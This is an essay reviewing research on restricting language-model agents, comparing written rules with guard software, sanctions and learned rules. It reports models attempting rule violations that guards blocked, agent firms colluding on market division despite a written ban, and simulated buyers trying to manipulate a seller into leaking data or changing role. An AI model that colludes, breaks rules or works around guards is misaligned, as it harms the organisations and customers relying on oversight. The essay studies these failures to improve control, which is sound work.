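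They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched pairs of agents. Two agents that obey the law earn 2 each. An agent that cheats an obedient one earns 10, and its victim loses 10. If both cheat, each loses 5. A punisher cheats too once it has detected a cheat. Compared with obeying, a cheat therefore gains 8 against an ordinary obedient agent and loses 7 against a punisher. Cheating is worse than obeying on average if there are more than eight punishers for every seven ordinary agents, assuming that cheats gain nothing from meeting each other.

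That is a lot of punishers, although a harsher penalty would reduce the number needed. If everybody knows about the threat and it is large enough, rational agents obey and the punishers never have to act. But the designer must be able to detect cheating, and the threat doesn't deter agents that don't work out the consequences.

The choice of law also affects how tempting it is to break it. Suppose two agents that both cooperated earned 0 each instead of 2. A law that told one agent in each pair to cooperate and the other to cheat would then produce the same total as a law that told everyone to cooperate. Since agents take either role equally often, their average payoff would also be the same. But an agent that always did what was best for itself against law-abiding partners would average 10 under the law that everyone cooperates and only 2.5 under the other, so the second law would need fewer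 punishers.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also tried to teach cooperation to agents that learn from rewards. In their experiments, a controlled "teacher" repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with a "student", and the best teaching method depended on what the student could remember.

The simplest student kept only a running estimate of each action's reward. Tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous move, worked poorly because the student couldn't connect a punishment with the move that had caused it. A policy calculated from a full model of the student worked very well, but took 12 hours to compute on the hardware of the time.

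A student that remembered the last round and cared about future rewards could make the connection. Tit-for-tat then produced cooperation almost 100% of the time, provided the student kept trying both actions often enough. When the student's experimentation faded quickly, a teacher that was the same kind of learner did better than tit-for-tat. A longer memory made the results worse, because the student had more situations to learn about and the extra information was irrelevant.

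## Restricting the actions of language-model agents

The learning agents in these experiments pick from a short list of moves. An agent built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, can propose almost any action it can describe. Companies connect these models to other software so that the models can refund customers, order stock or negotiate prices. At each step the model receives a prompt, a text containing its task, any rules and a record of what has happened so far.

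A company that wants to cap refunds at €50 can write the cap into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. It can also put a separate program, or guard, between the model and the payment system:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as an €80 refund on a certain order.
2. The guard checks the proposal against its rules and records.
3. If the rules allow the refund, the guard passes it on to the payment system. If not, no money moves and the model receives a refusal.
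4. The model can then propose something else, such as a refund of €50 or a request for a manager's approval.

The written cap is a norm, while the guard imposes a hard constraint, like the go-between programs in the electronic auction. The constraint holds even if the model misunderstands the cap or a customer talks it into an exception. But a guard can only stop actions that pass through it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that software can't fully enforce rules about physical conditions. If a room must stay below 26 degrees, software can refuse a command to turn up the heating, but it can't stop the sun from warming the room.

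### Two routes to zero violations

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares written rules with guards. It is the first study from POLIS, a research programme on rules for systems of AI agents, and covers 5,280 episodes, 2,304 of them in the main experiment. In each main-experiment episode, a model plans the work on a restricted file that belongs to an organisation called Alpha. The model can give the file to a specialist inside Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval or, in some episodes, after an authorised procedure has removed the sensitive content.

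Using Beta's specialist is worth 10 points, or 9 with approval. X lowered the value of the immediate internal option from 10 points to 8, 5 and 2, to see whether models would break the rule when obeying it became less attractive. Four models worked through the same 96 scenarios under six regimes, which gives 384 episodes per regime. Five of the regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
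|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

In the sixth regime, the guard let some violations through because it relied on records that could change during the work.

Under the detailed written rule, there were no violations because no model tried to break the rule. With the guard that checked the original permission, models attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped every attempt. In 44 of those episodes the model then found a permitted way to finish the task, and in the other seven it never finished.

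Episodes earned an average of 6.78 points with this guard and 6.24 with the detailed written rule, after deductions for things like blocked actions. The deductions are too small to explain the gap, so models under the written rule must have chosen less valuable routes. The rule required them to use a permitted internal route whenever one was available, which, taken literally, means accepting 2 points even when an approved transfer would earn 9. The written rule probably discouraged more than necessary, while the guard blocked only what the original permission ruled out.

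Finding no violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. When X reworded the same tasks in a separate test, the violation rate rose to 1.7% under the detailed written rule but stayed at 0% with the guard.

These results can't show whether guards are better than written rules, because the models were also told different things under each regime. The detailed rule explained that summarising, translating or relabelling a file doesn't lift its restriction. In the guard regimes, the models received a description of what the guard checks and a reminder that they could choose again after a refusal. X plans an experiment that varies the information and the guard separately. An organisation can use both approaches by explaining a rule clearly and checking every action.

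The planner is the only language model in these episodes, and each episode ends when the planner hands the file to a capable specialist. The experiment therefore tests how one agent responds to rules when no other agent reacts to what it does.

### A cap that agents can see

In X's second experiment, four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent sees what all four tasks need and are worth, then submits a single request. If the requests add up to more than 100, each agent receives a share in proportion to its request.

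In one version, the software cuts any request above 30 down to 30 without telling the agents the limit. This is replacement with the nearest permitted action. In another version the agents know the cap before they choose, as they would with masking. X looked at agents that needed fewer than 30 units and counted how many asked for exactly 30, out of 256 requests in each case:

| Agents' instructions | Cap hidden | Cap shown | Cap shown, with a reminder to request only what the task needs |
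|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own side's payoff | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Maximise the total payoff | 2 | 16 | 0 |

The effect is small, but a cap of 30 gives an agent that needs 20 units no reason to change its request. In the theory of restrictions, an announced cap tells agents what they may not do, but some of these models seem to have treated the number as a suggestion of how much to ask for. A governor that announces limits to language models therefore has to watch for changes in behaviour that the limits don't require.

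Instructing agents to maximise everyone's total payoff could also make sharing less efficient. Without a cap, this instruction lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's efficiency score from 0.997, when each agent looked after itself, to 0.825, because some agents took it as a reason to request enough capacity for the whole group. A hidden cap raised the score to 0.958, and a congestion charge raised it to 0.968. X identified this pattern only after its main analysis, in 24 games with a single model, so the finding needs a separate test.

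### When a written ban barely works

The detailed written rule worked in the file experiment, but such rules don't work in every setting. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms in a two-product version of the Cournot game. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past outputs, prices and profits, and they kept notes from round to round. In an earlier experiment of this kind, firms had divided the market, each concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply.

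The researchers tested six pairings of models, with 90 runs under each of three regimes:

- **No rule.** The firms only have instructions to make a profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also forbids collusion and market division.
- **Public rules with sanctions.** A program looks for signs of collusion in the public record. It starts with warnings, then takes 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and finally suspends the firm. Firms can earn their way back to good standing.

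The researchers rated collusion as severe in 50% of runs with no rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with sanctions. The average scores on their scale from 0 to 4 were 3.10, 3.02 and 1.82, in that order. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average was higher with the written ban (3.60) than with no rule (2.93).

The sanctions leave the firms' proposed outputs unaltered, except for suspension, which forces a firm's output to zero. If the other sanctions work, they do so by making collusion unprofitable, which requires the chance of detection times the resulting loss to be at least as large as the gain. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the loss must be at least 400. The program used suspension only 12 times, compared with 303 warnings and 427 fines, so the study is evidence for enforcing norms but provides little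 evidence about hard constraints.

It is also unclear how much the buyers gained. The score measures how far firms specialise and how concentrated each product's market is, and the program sanctions firms for nearly the same things. Firms could improve their score without lowering prices.

In the earlier experiment, a product's price is 100 minus half its total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50. At the Nash equilibrium, the cheaper producer makes 46.7 units, the other makes 26.7, and the price is 63.3. The language models often settled at about 80 and 5 units instead. This would count as severe collusion on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scale, yet the price is only 57.5 and each firm earns slightly less than at the equilibrium. A rule that pushed these firms back to the equilibrium would make buyers pay more. Total profits in the new study were 16% lower with sanctions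 than with no rule, but this may reflect the fines as well as stronger competition.

Written rules appear to do even worse in a test reported in *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model sold goods to 50 simulated buyers, who made extremely low offers, sought private information or tried to talk the seller into a different role. Violations occurred in 94% of negotiations with no control, 98% with a written policy and none when software checked every action.

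However, the 98% is weak evidence against written rules, because a well-behaved seller could easily fail some of the checks. One rejects any price above the buyer's maximum of 120, even though negotiations open at 180 and the system leaves the maximum out of its feedback to the seller. Another rejects any message containing words such as "password", even if the seller is refusing to discuss passwords.

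The detailed rule in the file experiment banned a specific act and left a permitted alternative worth almost as much as the banned one. The ban on market division concerned a pattern that builds up over many rounds, and obeying it could conflict with the instruction to make a profit. The first kind of rule may be much easier for models to follow.

### Refuse, replace or ask again

Agents can complete more tasks without violations when software replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones instead of only blocking them. When Shi and colleagues' software only blocked forbidden actions, 60% of negotiations ended in a deal without a violation, after an average of 8.5 rounds. When the software replaced those actions, 94% ended this way, after an average of 3.1 rounds. For example, if the seller offered a price below its minimum of 90, the software changed the offer to 90.

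A fixed program picks the replacement under this scheme, so the model doesn't choose again. Shi and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, an existing guard that they set up to give the model one chance to revise each rejected proposal. Neither system let a violation through. Negotiations ended in a deal without a violation 88% of the time with automatic replacement and 92% of the time with revision by the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of 50.

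For prices, it hardly mattered who supplied the alternative, because the obvious substitute for a price below the minimum is the minimum itself. A forbidden email has no obvious substitute, and the model is better placed to find an alternative because it has information about the email's purpose.

### Turning failures into new rules

A designer can't list every harmful action in advance, least of all for agents that can write anything. Shi and colleagues therefore let their system learn rules from its own failures. As in the counting method, observed behaviour determines the bans, but each new ban has to pass a test before it takes effect:

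1. When a harmful action gets through, a language model drafts a rule against actions of that kind.
2. The system replays three negotiations with difficult buyers and three with ordinary ones, with and without the new rule.
3. The rule passes only if it stops at least one violation, no violations get through in the trial and no additional harmless actions are blocked. It must also either stop more violations than before or leave at least as many tasks successful.
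4. A rule that fails may go through one revision and a second test.
5. A final check removes duplicates and rules that the record doesn't support.

A learned rule can add to the designer's fixed rules but never relax them. Of 26 candidates, three passed, all against revealing payment details or moving payments off the platform. Shi and colleagues then tried the rules on new buyers, with two different models running the negotiations:

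| Rules in force | Violations, Qwen | Wrongful blocks, Qwen | Violations, Claude | Wrongful blocks, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 57.0% | 0% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Plus all 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| Plus the three that passed | 31.1% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |

The violation columns give the share of negotiations with difficult buyers in which at least one harmful action got through. The other columns give the share of negotiations with ordinary buyers in which the system blocked a harmless action. Three tested rules reduced violations about as much as all 26 and apparently caused fewer wrongful blocks, though in the Qwen test, which was small, the difference in wrongful blocks could be due to chance.

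Such a test would have rejected the counting method's ban on agent 2's harmless action b. But Shi and colleagues' process only adds rules, whereas the traffic program IRON also removes unnecessary ones.

The researchers told the seller to be gullible to produce failures to learn from, so the violation rates are not estimates for ordinary sellers. A Qwen model both applied the learned rules and judged the results. With Qwen, the rules reduced the share of negotiations that ended in any agreement from 99.4% to 83.9%, although the share that ended in agreement without a violation or a wrongful block hardly changed. The system still blocked some harmless messages to difficult buyers.

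A simpler test involved a shop that kept reordering goods already on their way. One learned rule, tested on products not used to learn it, stopped the duplicate order in all 12 risky cases and allowed the order in all 12 normal ones.

Failures can also guide changes to the prompt. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), six agents in two teams gather building materials on a grid. Every ten turns, the agent that has contributed least is eliminated, so hurting a rival can be as useful as working. Over 30 rounds of revision, a search program uses a language model to rewrite the agents' rules based on the results of earlier versions.

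Agents with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest completed 30% of the building work. With the revised rules, they completed 91%, and the overall score for output, survival and peace rose from 0.249 to 0.556. One of the most effective rules was to deposit materials as soon as an agent had them. Nothing enforced the rules, so written rules can coordinate agents when they specify exactly what to do. However, the search selected these rules for one game, and there is no evidence that they would help in another.

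### Does a check at the last moment leave autonomy intact?

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a check that applies only when an agent is about to do something serious, such as releasing software to customers. The agent keeps "full autonomy over planning and reasoning" but cannot carry out the action itself. It works like a courier:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central hub gives it a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
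2. The agent collects signed confirmations from independent services, for instance that the software passed its tests, that two reviewers approved it and that a scan found no serious security flaws.
3. The hub checks that each confirmation is genuine, carries the right identifier and hasn't expired.
4. If a fixed policy accepts the evidence, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a permit for that action alone.

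In Oesterle's terms, this restriction depends on the state, because releasing the software is allowed only once all the confirmations exist. Unlike a firm under a fixed cap, the agent can make the forbidden action available again by fixing the bugs.

The claim that this preserves autonomy is largely right if autonomy means deciding for oneself, because nobody inspects the agent's reasoning or chooses its next step. But the agent loses an option whenever a reviewer refuses an action, so the claim is weaker if autonomy also requires having options. Raz's man in the pit controls his own reasoning too, but Raz argues that he is not autonomous because his only options are trivial.

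Restricting what agents may do also affects how they plan. An agent that is told it will need two approvals will plan to get them, and one whose proposal has failed has to make a new plan. In the POLIS study, a visible cap changed the requests even of agents it didn't constrain. Restrictions don't control how agents think, but they are partly meant to change which plans are worth considering.

The loss may not matter much when the agent is a program. A company that can't release untested software loses little of value. The loss is greater in Salfeld-Nebgen's other example, an agent that prescribes medicine, because the sample policy refuses every patient under 18, whatever the clinical reasons. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the system doesn't ensure that the policy it enforces is the right one, and that a signed confirmation can be false. The proposal includes a prototype and these two worked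 examples, but no experiment testing how agents behave under it.

### What strict rules cost

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates agents that propose deals to one another. A formula estimates the probability that each deal is beneficial. The paper defines toxicity as the average probability of harm among accepted deals and bases welfare on the agents' payoffs.

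With no rules, welfare was 181.38 and toxicity was 0.300. The strict regime had a 10% tax on deals, random audits, reputations that faded over time, and a freeze on any agent whose toxicity exceeded 0.35. Under this regime, welfare was 40.2% lower, at 108.50, and toxicity was still 0.300.

This may not be a pure loss, because the two simulations had different agents. The simulation without rules had three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict one added a second opportunist and an openly hostile agent, and harmful deals did more damage in it. Keeping toxicity at the same level among worse agents might count as a success.

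Aiersilan and Savitt also changed the strict regime one part at a time, which is a fairer test:

| Strict regime | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| Without the tax | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| Without audits | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| Freeze only above 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| Freeze above 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |

The tax reduced welfare without improving safety. The freeze, the part of the strict regime most like a restriction, did reduce toxicity. A threshold of 0.35 lowered toxicity by about 8% compared with a threshold of 0.80, but it also reduced welfare by 26%. A threshold of 0.20 was worse for both toxicity and welfare, perhaps because it also shut out honest agents.

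The agents in these simulations follow fixed scripts and don't adapt to the rules, so they can't produce the kind of benefit that drivers get from a road closure in Braess' network. Some smaller tests used language models, but the 40.2% figure comes from the scripted agents.

### Agents that respond to one another

More recent experiments put several language models into the same game and let them react to each other. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents a shared fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs seven fish a round. In the governed version, agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, and software enforces those that pass. Limits on catches made up 47% of the proposals, and about a third of them passed.

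A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 fish a round, and the agents need only 35. With this lake, 75.0% of the 40 groups that made their own laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of the 40 groups that did not. The difference is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

When the lake's capacity shrank to 56, it could supply only 28 fish a round, and the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. A catch limit can stop agents from wasting fish but can't make a lake that supports four agents feed five. Adding a common reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, raised the share to 27.5%. When capacity fell to 65 instead, there were just enough fish if the agents saved early, but only 5% of groups managed it, with or without laws. Being able to pass a good restriction therefore doesn't guarantee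 that agents will find one in time.

A rule that is safer with one model may be more dangerous with another. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, ran 33,924 games in which three agents contribute to a common target. The versions of the game differed only in who was eliminated if the agents fell short. With Gemini 3 Pro, 9% of agents were lost when the rule eliminated the richest and 48% when it eliminated the poorest. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 58% and 46%.

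The wording of the rule also affected the outcome. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 22% of cases when the rule didn't specify who would bear the loss and in 81% when it did, although the payoffs were identical. Chen's rules distribute losses rather than forbid actions, but the finding is still a concern for a governor that treats its agents as black boxes. Such a governor has to test its restrictions, including the text that announces them, on the models in use, and test again whenever a model is replaced.

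All these experiments also assume a rule-enforcing program that every agent must accept. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) makes this point about Emergence World, a simulated town where language models vote, make laws and can commit crimes. Runs with different models started from the same conditions and ended in outcomes ranging from stable government to the death of the whole population. A single party ran all the agents and the rule-enforcing program. But when a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, each belongs to a different organisation, and neither has a reason to trust a guard that the other controls. Independent confirmations like those in Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal would let both sides check the evidence behind a decision, but the two sides would still have to agree on the policy and on whose confirmations count.
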